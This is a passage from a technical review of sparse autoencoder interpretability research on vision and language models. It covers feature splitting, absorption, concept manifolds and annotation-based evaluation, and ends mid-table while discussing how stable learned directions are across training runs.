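Splitting divides one concept among several latents. If the first axis now stands for "dog", and the second is positive for dogs facing left and negative for dogs facing right, the activations in this example are (4, 3) and (4, −3). A dictionary with the single direction (1, 0) captures the dog but leaves a squared error of 9 for each photo. With two latents, the SAE can use the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) and reconstruct each photo exactly with one latent active at strength 5, but neither latent represents dogs in general. An SAE could keep a general latent and add one for each side, but every photo would then need two active latents, and its L1 penalty would be 7 instead of 5.

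The result is harmless if the pieces are easy to name. In a language model, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found that one latent responded to words starting with a lowercase l and another to words starting with a capital L. Both are easy to name, and together they cover the letter. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks, and points out that the model's behaviour may depend on the lost general category. Pieces are harder to name when they divide a concept in ways people don't notice, and on patch tokens they may differ only in where they are active.

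In vision models, the sparsity level affects how many latents it takes to pick out a class. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, trained ReLU and TopK SAEs on image vectors from DINOv3 for ten ImageNet classes. They scored latents by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a latent's active images that show the class) and recall (the share of the class's images on which the latent is active). They then combined latents by requiring all of them to be active at once.

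In very sparse SAEs, combining more latents to identify a class usually lowered the F1 score. Zhang and colleagues suggest that different latents cover different portions of a class, so few images activate all of them. In denser SAEs, each latent responded to a broad range of images, and combining several could exclude images outside the class. Combining five latents from a ReLU SAE raised F1 for tench, a kind of fish, from 0.446 to 0.768. A latent that looks polysemantic by itself may therefore help define a concept when combined with others. At similar sparsity, wider ReLU dictionaries tended to need fewer latents per class, while the width of TopK dictionaries made little difference.

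### Absorption

In absorption, a general latent fails to activate on some inputs it should cover, and more specific latents activate instead. Suppose a bird produces the activation (1, 0) and a chicken, which has an extra feature, produces (1, 1). The second dimension is never active without the first. The obvious dictionary has one direction for "bird", (1, 0), and one for "what chickens add", (0, 1). A chicken then activates both, which gives an L1 penalty of 2.

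An SAE can lower its sparsity penalty with the same number of latents and still reconstruct perfectly. It keeps (1, 0) for birds but changes the second direction to (0.71, 0.71), which is the whole chicken. One latent at 1.41 now reconstructs a chicken by itself. The encoder keeps the bird latent at zero on chickens by subtracting the input's second number from its first, which gives 1 − 0 = 1 for other birds and 1 − 1 = 0 for chickens. The first latent now represents "bird, unless it is a chicken".

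Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, each got its own latent. They then made one feature (the specific one) occur only when another (the general one) was present. The general feature's latent stopped activating whenever the specific feature was present, and the specific latent's direction became the sum of both features. The other two features, which were still independent, each kept their own latent.

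The clearest demonstration in a trained model also comes from language. In Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that is active on most words starting with S but not on "short". A latent for "short" is active instead, and its direction contains a little of the "starts with S" direction. When they removed that component, the "short" latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's answer about the first letter. They found this effect, called absorption, in all of the several hundred language-model SAEs they tested, and more of it in wider or sparser dictionaries. With a denser code, first-letter latents activated on more of the right words but also on more of the wrong ones, so reducing sparsity isn't a simple remedy.

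Such gaps affect which directions count as unnamed. The label "bird" may fit all of a latent's top images and still fail to predict when the latent is active on new ones. If dozens of more specific latents have absorbed parts of the concept, an accurate description must include a long list of exceptions. A labelling procedure that requires a short, predictive description would then leave the latent unnamed, even though "bird" is one of the easiest concepts to name.

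In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) looked for absorption in vision. They trained six types of SAE on whole-image vectors from CLIP and DINOv2 and on patch vectors from Gemma-4 E2B, which processes images as well as text. Using 500,000 samples, they linked a general latent to a more specific one if the general latent was usually active when the specific one was. They then used another 500,000 samples to check whether the two latents' activation strengths also agreed.

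In TopK SAEs, the general latent was often weaker than the specific one, and its strength hardly rose with that of its specific latents. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption, because the general latent is weakened rather than silent when a specific latent is strong. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for language-model SAEs, describes a similar pattern as partial absorption. The method Grandien and colleagues used to link latents excludes the worst cases of ordinary absorption. A bird latent that is silent on most chickens would never have been linked to the chicken latent, so the study can't show how common such gaps are.

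The other rules changed the pattern but did not remove it. Both Matryoshka versions kept general latents active more often, but soft absorption remained. The version that nests the number of active latents produced by far the deepest hierarchy on CLIP. It had 1,147 latents at depth three or more, compared with 80 for TopK. The version that nests dictionary sizes learned mostly abstract latents, whose images were about as varied as a random selection. Matching pursuit produced no links on CLIP, because it reduces how often similar latents are active together.

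One of the deeper hierarchies contains a general latent that covers swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables. CLIP probably groups them because it learned from captions, where they share the word "pool". The latent can be named with that one word, but someone who compared only the pictures might see no common theme.

A general latent can have gaps that do not come from a hierarchy. In a TopK SAE for Gemma-2-2B, Zhang and colleagues found that the latent closest to "starts with s" was inactive on 682 tokens that start with s. A latent for the letters "st" was active on 306 of them, but it also covers the token "estanding", which starts with e, so the two latents overlap without either being a special case of the other. In such TopK SAEs, the general latent usually had a positive score on the tokens it missed, but K other latents scored higher. Similar crowding-out may cause the gap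 in DINOv2's "Elsewhere" latents, though this evidence comes from a language model.

### Matching latents to annotated concepts

The small examples show what training can favour, but not how it affects real dictionaries as they grow. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, measured this on two collections of images that people had already labelled. CUB contains bird photos labelled with 312 attributes, such as bill shape or breast pattern, and COCO contains everyday scenes labelled with 80 kinds of object.

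Klotz and colleagues trained TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU SAEs on CLS tokens from CLIP and DINOv2, with 128, 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 latents. For the first three types, they set K to 32 because that is the average number of attributes per bird photo. JumpReLU has no fixed K.

To match latents to an attribute, they ignored how strongly each latent was active and recorded only whether it was active at all. The simplest match is the latent with the highest F1 for the attribute. Because splitting can divide an attribute among several latents, they also built groups of up to three:

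1. Pick the latent that best fits the images with the attribute. The fit can give extra weight to precision, since other latents can supply the missing images.
2. Set aside the images this latent has covered, and pick the latent that best fits the rest.
3. Count the group as active if any of its latents is active. Stop when another latent no longer raises F1.

For example, an attribute might be present in ten images. Latent A is active on six of them and on nothing else, so its F1 is 0.75. Latent B is active on the other four and on one image without the attribute, so its F1 is 0.53. If the attribute is counted as present whenever either latent is active, the pair covers all ten images with one mistake, and F1 rises to 0.95. This rule repairs splitting, where several latents each cover part of an attribute. Zhang and colleagues instead required all the latents to be active, which narrows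 down latents that are too broad.

A large dictionary will also contain latents that match an attribute by chance. Klotz and colleagues therefore repeated the matching on SAEs with random, untrained weights, whose scores rose steadily with dictionary size. They subtracted these scores from those of the trained SAEs. Groups of latents still scored higher than single latents for all four types, on both image collections and with both vision models, as one would expect if splitting is common.

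### Editing one attribute at a time

A latent that matches "spotted breast" might respond to a species that has spots rather than to the spots themselves. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues made pairs of images that differ in one attribute. They edited photos with Flux2, an image generator, for example changing a bird's breast from plain to spotted while keeping its pose and background. In the COCO scenes they only removed objects, since adding them could look unnatural, as with a car in a kitchen. After automatic and manual checks, 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 COCO pairs remained.

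They then computed the Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score, or TAPAScore:

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

For each pair, the group of latents matched to the added attribute contributes 1 if it becomes active, −1 if it becomes inactive and 0 if nothing changes. Δ_add is the average over all pairs, and Δ_rem is the same average for the removed attribute. If the "spotted" latents switch on in a net 40 percent of pairs and the "plain" latents switch off in a net 30 percent, the score is 0.4 − (−0.3) = 0.7. The highest possible score is 2 for birds and 1 for COCO, where Δ_add is always zero. Unlike some existing scores, TAPAScore is close to zero for untrained SAEs.

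The table gives the results for CLIP, using groups of up to three latents.

| SAE type | Matching on birds | Response to edits on birds | Response to edits on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Rises up to 2,048 latents, then drops | Peaks early, then falls sharply | Falls in the larger dictionaries |
| BatchTopK | Peaks at 512, then falls | Follows the matching score | Falls in the larger dictionaries |
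| Matryoshka | Peaks at 256, then falls | Follows the matching score | Rises up to 2,048, then levels off, but is lower overall |
| JumpReLU | Dips at 256, then rises up to 4,096 | Fluctuates around a stable level | Falls only at 4,096 |

The TopK results on birds show most clearly that a better match with annotations can mislead. As the dictionary grows, its latents match the annotations better but respond less when someone changes the annotated attribute. This could happen if the latents split by species. A large dictionary might contain separate latents for three species with spotted breasts, which as a group would match "spotted breast" well, but painting spots on some other bird wouldn't activate any of them. This explanation is a guess, because Klotz and colleagues didn't check whether the matched latents follow species.

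JumpReLU and Matryoshka are exceptions to the decline. JumpReLU's groups keep responding to edited birds at every dictionary size, though its single latents respond less beyond 512 latents. Matryoshka keeps improving on COCO up to 2,048 latents. Fixing the number of active latents per image may contribute to TopK's decline, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause because JumpReLU also differs from TopK in how many latents are active.

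The response to edits tends to decline in large dictionaries, more so for CLIP than for DINOv2, but there are several exceptions. On birds with DINOv2, BatchTopK's response is fairly stable across dictionary sizes, and Matryoshka's is best in the largest dictionaries. TopK and JumpReLU peak at 256 to 512 latents and then decline, though TopK declines less steeply than with CLIP. On COCO, the decline is mild.

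A shortage of data may partly explain this. CUB has only 5,994 training images, and with one CLS token per image, the largest dictionary has two latents for every three training activations. On CUB, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed test images worse as they grew, which suggests overfitting. Overfitting can't fully explain it, because on COCO reconstruction improved with size while the response to edits still fell for three of the four types. All of these dictionaries are small. The two smallest have fewer latents than the activations have dimensions, and the largest has about an eighth as many as the DINOv2 dictionary of Fel and colleagues. A different size may work best for an SAE trained on millions of images.

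Klotz and colleagues also varied K from 8 to 128 in TopK SAEs with 1,024 latents on CLIP. On birds, matching was best at 16 and 32 and fell sharply above that. On COCO, matching held steady up to 32 and then fell, and the response to edits was best at 32. On birds, the response to edits was highest at small K, then fell and partly recovered at large K. The best compromise was a K of 16 to 32, far below the 500 or more active latents per patch that Joseph and colleagues reported for CLIP, although a limit for CLS tokens may not suit patches.

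The edited pairs have some noise. In a blind check, reviewers rejected about 11 percent of the bird pairs that had passed the automatic filter. Edits also affected latents that should have stayed the same. Groups matched to unedited attributes switched on or off in about 12 percent of cases on COCO and 21 percent on birds. Klotz and colleagues consider this low, but the rate for birds is about one in five.

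### What annotations can and cannot credit

Klotz and colleagues compared the SAEs with supervised probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the original activations, one per attribute. On the bird attributes, every SAE scored well below the probes. The activations therefore contain information about these attributes that neither a single latent nor a group of three isolates. Some of it may be spread over more latents. When they allowed groups of up to 20 in one TopK SAE, half of the attributes used no more than five latents, and very few used more than ten. People had already named and labeled these attributes, so a dictionary can fail to give even a named concept its own direction.

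The annotations also limit how well a latent can score. One group of latents matched to "orange upperparts" was most active on four orange birds, but three of them had the colour on their underparts. The group seems to represent "orange bird", which is easy to name, but three of its four top images counted as errors under the annotations. For "striped breast", one of the top images was clearly striped but wrongly annotated. For "purple underparts", none of the top images was right, probably because the attribute is so rare that the SAE never learned a latent for it. A latent matched to "sports ball" was most active on four tennis scenes, one of which showed no ball, so it may represent tennis.

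Klotz and colleagues suspect that some of the unmatched latents capture low-level or background properties that still matter to the vision model. Their test can't confirm this, because it scores a latent for an unannotated concept, including one people have no word for, the same as a latent that fits noise. Their advice to use moderate dictionary sizes therefore applies to the annotated concepts. A larger dictionary could respond less reliably to edits of a bird's breast and still contain more directions for unannotated concepts.

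## Concepts that occupy more than one direction

Some directions in DINOv2's dictionary come in opposite pairs. Fel and colleagues found one direction for a person on the left of the image and an almost exactly opposite one for a person on the right. Other pairs cover black and white shirts, and vertical and horizontal lines. A latent can't go below zero, so an SAE needs two latents for an axis with two ends. Both ends of these axes are easy to name, but if a concept takes up a curve, a region or a wide area of the image, the SAE may divide it among many latents, each of which may look meaningless alone.

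### Concepts that lie on a curve

Suppose a vision model stores a curve's orientation as a point on a circle, so that a curve at angle θ adds (cos θ, sin θ) to the activation. Only the angle varies, but the circle takes up two dimensions. Researchers call this kind of shape a manifold, meaning a smooth set of points that varies in only a few ways inside a much larger space.

An SAE could cover the circle with four directions: right, up, left and down. A curve at 30 degrees would then activate "right" at 0.87 and "up" at 0.5, for an L1 penalty of 1.37. The SAE could instead use twelve directions, one every 30 degrees. The best-fitting latent alone would then closely reconstruct any curve. The squared error would be at most 0.07, when the curve is 15 degrees from the latent, and the L1 penalty would never exceed 1. With only one active latent, the four-direction dictionary can leave a squared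 error of 0.5. The sparsity rules that cause feature splitting therefore also favour the twelve narrow latents.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, give a general account of this choice. They model an activation as a sum of points, one from each of a few manifolds. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, the model reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. An SAE captures a manifold M if one small, fixed set S of latents, about as many as the manifold has dimensions, reconstructs every point on it to within a small error ε:

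$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_{i \in S} z_i(x)\,d_i \Big\rVert \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \in M$$

An SAE that doesn't capture the manifold may instead shatter it, as with the twelve narrow latents. Each latent then covers its own stretch of the manifold, and latents for different stretches are rarely active together. In the third possibility, dilution, many latents with overlapping stretches are active at once, and no small group of them is enough to capture the manifold.

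Neurons in the visual cortex cover edge angles in a similar way. Each responds most to one angle and less to nearby angles, and neuroscientists call a plot of the response against the angle a tuning curve. Gorton's curve latents in InceptionV1 appear to be tuned like this too. A latent that fits noise shouldn't have a smooth tuning curve, so measuring a latent's response to stimuli that vary in one quantity is a good way to recognise a fragment of a concept. But the researcher has to guess which quantity to vary, and may have nothing to base the guess on when the direction is unnamed.

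Bhalla and colleagues studied real SAEs only on a language model, Llama-3.1-8B. They filled sentence templates with ages, temperatures, colour codes, days and years, and recorded the activations. Days formed a circle and years a helix. When they moved an activation along one of these shapes, for instance from Wednesday towards Thursday, the probabilities of the model's next words changed smoothly, so the shapes affect the model's output.

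They then trained five types of SAE and asked how many latents each needed to reconstruct a shape. Adding latents kept improving reconstruction well beyond the number of dimensions the shape occupies, which is dilution. On the years helix, many latents responded to the last digit, so they were active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. Some fragments are easy to label, such as "years ending in 7", but in diluted codes one latent may respond to several stretches of one manifold, which is much harder to describe.

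### Finding the rest of a family

Comparing directions seems the obvious way to find a fragment's relatives, but it misses many of them. Of the twelve curve directions, neighbours have an inner product of 0.87, while two that are 90 degrees apart have an inner product of 0, the same as two unrelated directions. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, argue that overlap means little without the latents' activity. They measure how two latents interact by

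$$I_{ij} = (d_i \cdot d_j)\;\pi_{ij}\;M_{ij}$$

where π is how often both are active and M is the average product of their values when they are. Neighbouring curve latents that are never active together have an interaction of zero despite their large overlap. The same total can also come from two latents that are often weakly active together or rarely but strongly active together, so all three factors are worth recording. Costa and Tolooshams tested the measure on a small language model and on handwritten digits, not on a large vision model.

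Bhalla and colleagues group latents by activity alone. They set sᵢ to 1 when latent i is active and to −1 when it isn't, then fit an Ising model, which physicists first used for magnets:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if two latents tend to be active together and negative if they tend not to be, once the model has accounted for all the other latents. Latents that jointly capture a manifold have positive couplings, and those that shatter it have strongly negative ones. The method therefore groups latents with strong couplings, whether positive or negative.

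They compared five measures of similarity on nine Llama latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising couplings and the chance that one latent is active given another separated the three families most cleanly, unlike inner products between directions. They then ran the method on a whole SAE without specifying which concepts to look for. It found groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and one they hadn't known about, which seems to represent how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is.

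The uncertainty group is the most direct evidence that grouping can make latents nameable. But it is a single example from a language model, and Bhalla and colleagues don't test whether the description predicts the latents' activity on new text. They call such grouping a workaround, because latents that respond to several manifolds make the couplings less clear. Strong couplings can be misleading too. In a vision model, a latent for kitchens and one for the open sea would also rarely be active together, even though they aren't parts of one concept.

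In a fair test of grouping on images, a label for the group, such as "curves", should predict when any member is active on new images, and a member's place in the group, such as its angle, should predict which member is active. The labels should also do better than labels for random groups of the same size, since a broad label like "outdoor scenes" might fit many collections of latents. If the grouping passes this test, the individual latents were fragments of a larger structure. Failure wouldn't rule this out, because the grouping may have missed the structure they belong to.

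### The shape each type of SAE presupposes

How an SAE divides a concept also depends on where its sparsity rule lets a latent be active. Hindupur and colleagues compared ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK on this point, then designed a new type of SAE, SpaDE.

| SAE type | Where a latent is active | Concepts it suits |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | Concepts that a flat cut separates from everything else, whatever their number of dimensions |
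| TopK | In a set of cones around certain directions | Concepts that differ in angle and all have the same number of dimensions |
| SpaDE | Near a landmark point | Concepts that lie at a distance from one another |

SpaDE measures the squared distance from an activation to each of a set of learned landmarks, rather than how far the activation points along a direction. It converts these distances into latent values that are never negative and add up to 1. The values for distant landmarks are exactly zero, and the number of active latents can vary between activations.

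Hindupur and colleagues first tried the four types on artificial clusters of points, each representing a concept. In two dimensions, a flat cut could isolate the clusters far from the origin but not those closer in. ReLU and JumpReLU had latents with a perfect F1 score of 1 for one of the outer clusters, but never exceeded 0.5 for an inner one. SpaDE reached 1 for both. Someone inspecting the ReLU latent for the inner cluster would see a mixture of concepts and might call the latent polysemantic, although the cluster's concept forms one compact group.

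They also built five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions. A TopK SAE could explain 80 percent of a cluster's variance only when K was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. If K is 8 and a concept has 30 dimensions, the SAE can't describe most examples of the concept well and may use different latents for different examples.

Hindupur and colleagues trained SAEs with 200 latents on DINOv2, using images from ten ImageNet classes. SpaDE's best latents matched the classes most closely, with a perfect F1 for tench, English springers, French horns and gas pumps. Others responded to parts such as fins, eyes and snouts. This fits the idea that some failures come from a mismatch of shape, but the test was small. It used fewer latents than DINOv2 has dimensions, and all the classes have names. The researchers also warn that SpaDE can produce overly specialised latents when it is too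 sparse.

A different type of SAE could help identify fragments, which are latents that each cover only part of a concept. If the images that activate a latent also activate a single nameable latent in an SAE designed for a better-suited shape, the original latent was probably a fragment. This works only for shapes that someone has already built into an SAE.

### Sums of convex regions

Fel and colleagues also replace directions with landmarks in their hypothesis about DINOv2. They had found that an image's patch tokens vary smoothly between a few extreme points, and that most of this structure remains after they remove information about position. They suggest that an activation is a sum of points from several convex regions. A region is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The region's corners are the landmarks, which they call archetypes.

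A patch on a rabbit might combine a point near the "rabbit" corner of an animal region, a point halfway between "left" and "centre" in a position region, and a point near the "foreground" corner of a depth region. In symbols,

$$x = \sum_{i \in S}\;\sum_{j \in T_i} z_j a_j, \qquad z_j \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{j \in T_i} z_j = 1$$

where S is the small set of regions in use, Tᵢ lists the corners of region i, and aⱼ is the position of corner j. Mathematicians call the set of all such sums of points a Minkowski sum, so Fel and colleagues call the idea the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis.

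The weights in each region must add up to 1, which is the main difference from the linear representation hypothesis. A patch can't become more rabbit-like without becoming less like the other animals, and its rabbit weight can't exceed 1. An SAE lets its latents vary independently, so it could easily learn a direction that mixes "rabbit", "left" and "foreground", or one that covers only part of the animal region. Either direction could be hard to name even though each region has a simple theme.

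Part of the argument for the hypothesis comes from how attention works. An attention head averages a set of vectors, called values, using positive weights that add up to 1, so its output lies in their convex hull. The layer transforms each head's output linearly, which keeps these regions convex, and adds the results, so the layer's output lies in the Minkowski sum of the transformed regions. This proof covers one attention layer with given values. In a transformer, the values depend on the image, so it doesn't follow that DINOv2 uses the same archetypes for every image.

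Fel and colleagues also made three checks on DINOv2's last layer:

- Straight lines between two tokens soon left the area where real tokens lie, while paths through a chain of neighbouring tokens stayed close to it. They interpret this as movement along the faces of the regions.
- About ten archetypes per image reconstructed the tokens at least as well as an SAE, even though every reconstruction had to be a weighted average of the archetypes.
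- When they sorted the archetypes by how often they were active together, they saw distinct blocks, as one would expect if each region has its own corners.

The first check is weak support because a path from token to token stays near real tokens by construction. A sum of convex regions is also convex, so it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The result therefore fits the hypothesis only if tokens fill just part of the sum, for instance because they lie on its surface or because different tokens use different regions. In the second check, the archetypes have an easier task than the dictionary because they only need to represent one image, while the dictionary must represent every image. Fel and colleagues say that other geometries could produce the same patterns, and call the idea a working hypothesis.

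If the hypothesis is right, a fragment should belong to a block of latents that trade off against one another, with a theme such as depth or position. The effect of moving an activation towards an archetype should also grow until it peaks at the archetype, whereas in the linear picture, moving along a direction produces no such peak.

Activations alone don't always determine what the regions are. A rectangle 4 units wide and 2 units high is the Minkowski sum of a horizontal line of length 4 and a vertical line of length 2, but it is also the sum of that vertical line and two horizontal lines of lengths 1 and 3. Fel and colleagues prove that Minkowski sums generally have many such decompositions, and suggest using attention weights and the output of each head to choose between them. A researcher could therefore find a block that has a clear theme but isn't a unit the model uses.

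An SAE that learns landmarks, such as SpaDE, doesn't solve this either. Bhalla and colleagues prove that its landmarks represent whole combinations, not the separate parts. With three regions of ten corners each, 30 archetypes are enough if the SAE can treat the regions separately. If each landmark must represent a combination, such as "rabbit, left, foreground", there are 1,000 possible combinations.

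### Objects that an SAE cuts up across patches

An SAE can also fragment a concept that has a single, simple direction in activation space, because the concept covers many patches of the image. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou et al., 2026) traces this to the usual loss, which computes the error and the sparsity penalty separately for every patch and adds them up. Shuffling the patches therefore leaves the total unchanged, and a latent that is active on nine adjoining patches of grass adds as much to the loss as one that is active on nine scattered patches. The loss neither rewards a latent for covering a whole object nor penalises one for leaving holes in the middle. The activations do have spatial structure, however. In DINOv2, a patch's neighbours predict its activation better than an equal number of random patches from the same image.

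Mencattini and colleagues add this structure to the loss in an SAE they call Spatial-SAE. It splits the code of each patch into a smooth part s, for content shared with neighbouring patches, and a local part r, for things like boundaries and small objects. Each part has its own share of the dictionary. The encoder works out the smooth part from the neighbouring patches only, without seeing the patch itself. It subtracts the smooth reconstruction from the patch's activation and encodes what is left as the local part. The loss gains the following terms, where the sums over (i, j) cover pairs of neighbouring patches, here with equal weights:

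$$\frac{\mu}{2}\Big[\sum_{(i,j)}\lVert s_i - s_j\rVert_2^2 \;+\; \kappa\sum_i \lVert r_i\rVert_2^2 - \sum_{(i,j)}\lVert r_i - r_j\rVert_2^2\Big]$$

The first term penalises differences between neighbours in the smooth part. The other two favour differences in the local part, with κ just large enough to keep their total from going below zero.

Suppose a latent is active at strength 1 on a block of three by three patches, away from the edge of a 16 by 16 grid in which each patch has up to four neighbours. Twelve neighbouring pairs differ, so the smooth term is 12 before the factor μ/2. It is 36 for nine isolated patches and 16 for the block with a hole in the middle. In the local part, where κ is about 7.9, the penalty is about 59 for the block and about 35 for the isolated patches. The local part therefore penalises compact areas more than isolated details, while the smooth part does the opposite.

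To test recovery, Mencattini and colleagues generated artificial activations from 256 known directions, some active over broad areas and some in small spots. They report that Spatial-SAE recovered the directions better than an ordinary SAE in an average of 288 of 300 settings (60 spatial layouts with five seeds each) across four SAE types. It did better in every comparison for TopK and BatchTopK, nearly every one for JumpReLU, and about 85 percent for ReLU. It reconstructed the activations better in every JumpReLU comparison and worse in all the others.

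Spatial-SAE had a large advantage in these tests because it received the smooth and local signals separately, while the ordinary SAE received only their sum. In additional TopK tests, a version with the separated signals but no spatial penalty beat the ordinary SAE in 98 to 99 percent of comparisons. Adding the penalty raised F1 by up to another 6.9 percentage points. The 288 wins therefore don't show how well the method can separate the two signals by itself.

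The DINOv2 experiment is more informative here because Spatial-SAE had to estimate both parts from ordinary activations. Mencattini and colleagues used ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which people have outlined and labelled every region. For each class, they expressed the best latent's F1 as a percentage of a supervised probe's F1. With TopK, the average rose from 57.5 to 65.4. Region coherence, which measures whether two patches in the same region have more similar codes than two patches the same distance apart in different regions, rose from 15.5 to 25.9. Both measures improved for all four SAE types, as did a language model's blind ratings of the latents.

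Spatial-SAE reconstructs fine detail less well than an ordinary SAE. Its explained variance is 0.11 lower for patterns that change slowly across the image and 0.37 lower for those that change from patch to patch. Mencattini and colleagues consider this acceptable because they believe concepts don't occur at such fine scales. But their tests define a concept as a labelled region, which favours broad areas. The loss of fine detail could cause Spatial-SAE to miss some of DINOv2's border directions, which are active only along narrow outlines and are among the harder ones to name.

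DINOv2's "Elsewhere" latents have a gap in their activation maps on the object. If that gap comes from the model and not from the SAE, a smoothness penalty on holes would push the SAE to remove a real property of the direction. A more continuous map is easier to label, but it doesn't necessarily describe the model more accurately.

Mencattini and colleagues trained new SAEs, so they show that better-connected latents exist, but not that any particular scattered latent was a piece of one. A researcher could test whether scattered latents are pieces by taking several from an ordinary SAE that are active on different parts of the same object and combining their maps. If they are pieces, the combined map should cover that kind of object in new images and fit a short label, while the combined map of a random group of equally active latents should do neither.

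## Whether the same directions return in a second run or another model

An SAE's weights start as random numbers, so two training runs on the same activations can end with different directions. A direction that reflects something in the vision model should tend to appear in other runs too, so one that appears in no other run may be an accident of training.

### Matching two dictionaries

Latents have no fixed order, so latent 12 in one run may correspond to latent 4,087 in another. Researchers therefore match directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Some match each direction with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary. Others use the Hungarian algorithm, which gives every direction exactly one partner and makes the total similarity as high as possible. For two dictionaries of M directions each, the average similarity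 under the best pairing π is

$$\text{Stability} = \max_{\pi}\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} d_i \cdot d'_{\pi(i)}$$

Studies report either this average or the share of directions whose match exceeds a threshold, often 0.5 or 0.7.

The threshold and the dictionary size can each change the answer completely. Suppose a model stores "dog" on one axis, whether the dog faces left or right on a second, and whether it is indoors or outdoors on a third. The four kinds of dog photo are equally common, with activations (4, ±3, ±3), and the SAE can use only one latent per photo.

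- **One latent.** Every run learns (1, 0, 0), so all directions return.
- **Two latents.** One run may split the dogs by side, with directions (0.8, ±0.6, 0), and another by place, with (0.8, 0, ±0.6). Both leave a squared error of 9 per photo, so the loss favours neither. Any direction from one run has a similarity of 0.64 with any direction from the other. At a threshold of 0.5, all directions return. At 0.7, none do.
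- **Four latents.** Each kind of photo can have its own direction, and the runs can agree again.

### Repeated runs on language models

The most detailed measurements come from language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M, a small language model, using the same data in the same order and changing only the seed. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder row and its direction both matched the same latent in the other run, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42 percent of latents were shared. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, the figure was 30 percent. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 percent of a run's latents appeared in no other run. Larger dictionaries and more latents active at once lowered the overlap, while longer training raised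 it.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2. For each direction, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a match, again using a threshold of 0.7. About 52 percent of directions had a match in at least 95 percent of runs, and about 10 percent had one in at most 5 percent. More training reduced this unstable group but didn't eliminate it.

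Removing the unstable latents did less damage to reconstruction and to the language model's next-word prediction than removing a quarter as many stable ones. But the unstable latents weren't pure noise, since the unstable directions of one run, taken together, occupied much the same part of the activation space as those of another.

Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data in 32 dimensions. They gave each of 80 features its own direction and put another 20 features in a single plane. The 80 directions returned in nearly every run, but those in the plane had a match in only about a quarter of runs because each run divided the plane differently. An unstable direction can therefore be part of a larger structure that is stable across runs, and comparing directions one at a time would not reveal this.

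### Archetypal SAEs and the shared starting point

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained TopK SAEs on DINOv2 with four seeds and found an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 between runs. They interpret this, as a first approximation, to mean that half the concepts return and half are new. The average alone can't show that, because it would also be 0.5 if every direction had turned by 60 degrees.

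To reduce this instability, Fel and colleagues require each direction to be a weighted average of real activations, which keeps it inside the activations' convex hull. For instance, with activations at (4, 0), (0, 4) and (4, 4), the SAE could use (2, 2) but not (−1, 0). A relaxed version lets each direction move a short distance outside the hull. They report that the constraint makes dictionaries much more stable, and that the relaxed version reconstructs activations as well as ordinary SAEs do.

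Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, attribute the stability to the shared starting point rather than the constraint. In practice, an archetypal SAE builds its directions from the centres of clusters of activations, and every run starts from the same centres, so the dictionaries are identical before training begins. To separate the two effects, they trained an ordinary TopK SAE from the same centres, using DINOv2 patch tokens from photos of rabbits. They report distances, which the table converts to average similarities.

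| SAE | Starting directions | Average similarity between runs | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Random | 0.57 | 0.573 |
| Archetypal | Cluster centres | 0.76 | 0.542 |
| TopK | Cluster centres | 0.93 | 0.570 |

The shared start alone gives the highest stability. Adding the constraint lowers stability and reduces explained variance by about three points. The test covers only one image class and one set of training choices, so the constraint could still help with others. Brzozowski and Chung also gave archetypal runs different random starts, but only on Pythia. Those runs moved closer together during training, though more slowly than ordinary TopK runs.

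Cosine similarity can also exaggerate agreement when activations lie far from zero. The vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a similarity of 0.8, but subtracting their mean, (3, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. In DINOv2, the average similarity between cluster centres was 0.30 before Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean and about zero afterwards. The Archetypal SAE paper describes a step that would correct this, but Brzozowski and Chung didn't find it in the public code. The figures in the table include the correction.

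### Second runs on six vision transformers

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, a study of what people can recognise in SAE directions, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) trained a second TopK SAE for each of six models. They counted a direction as stable if its nearest neighbour in the second dictionary had a similarity above 0.5.

| Model | Directions that returned |
|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 83.7% |
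| ViT-B, trained on labelled images | 80.4% |
| SigLIP | 76.6% |
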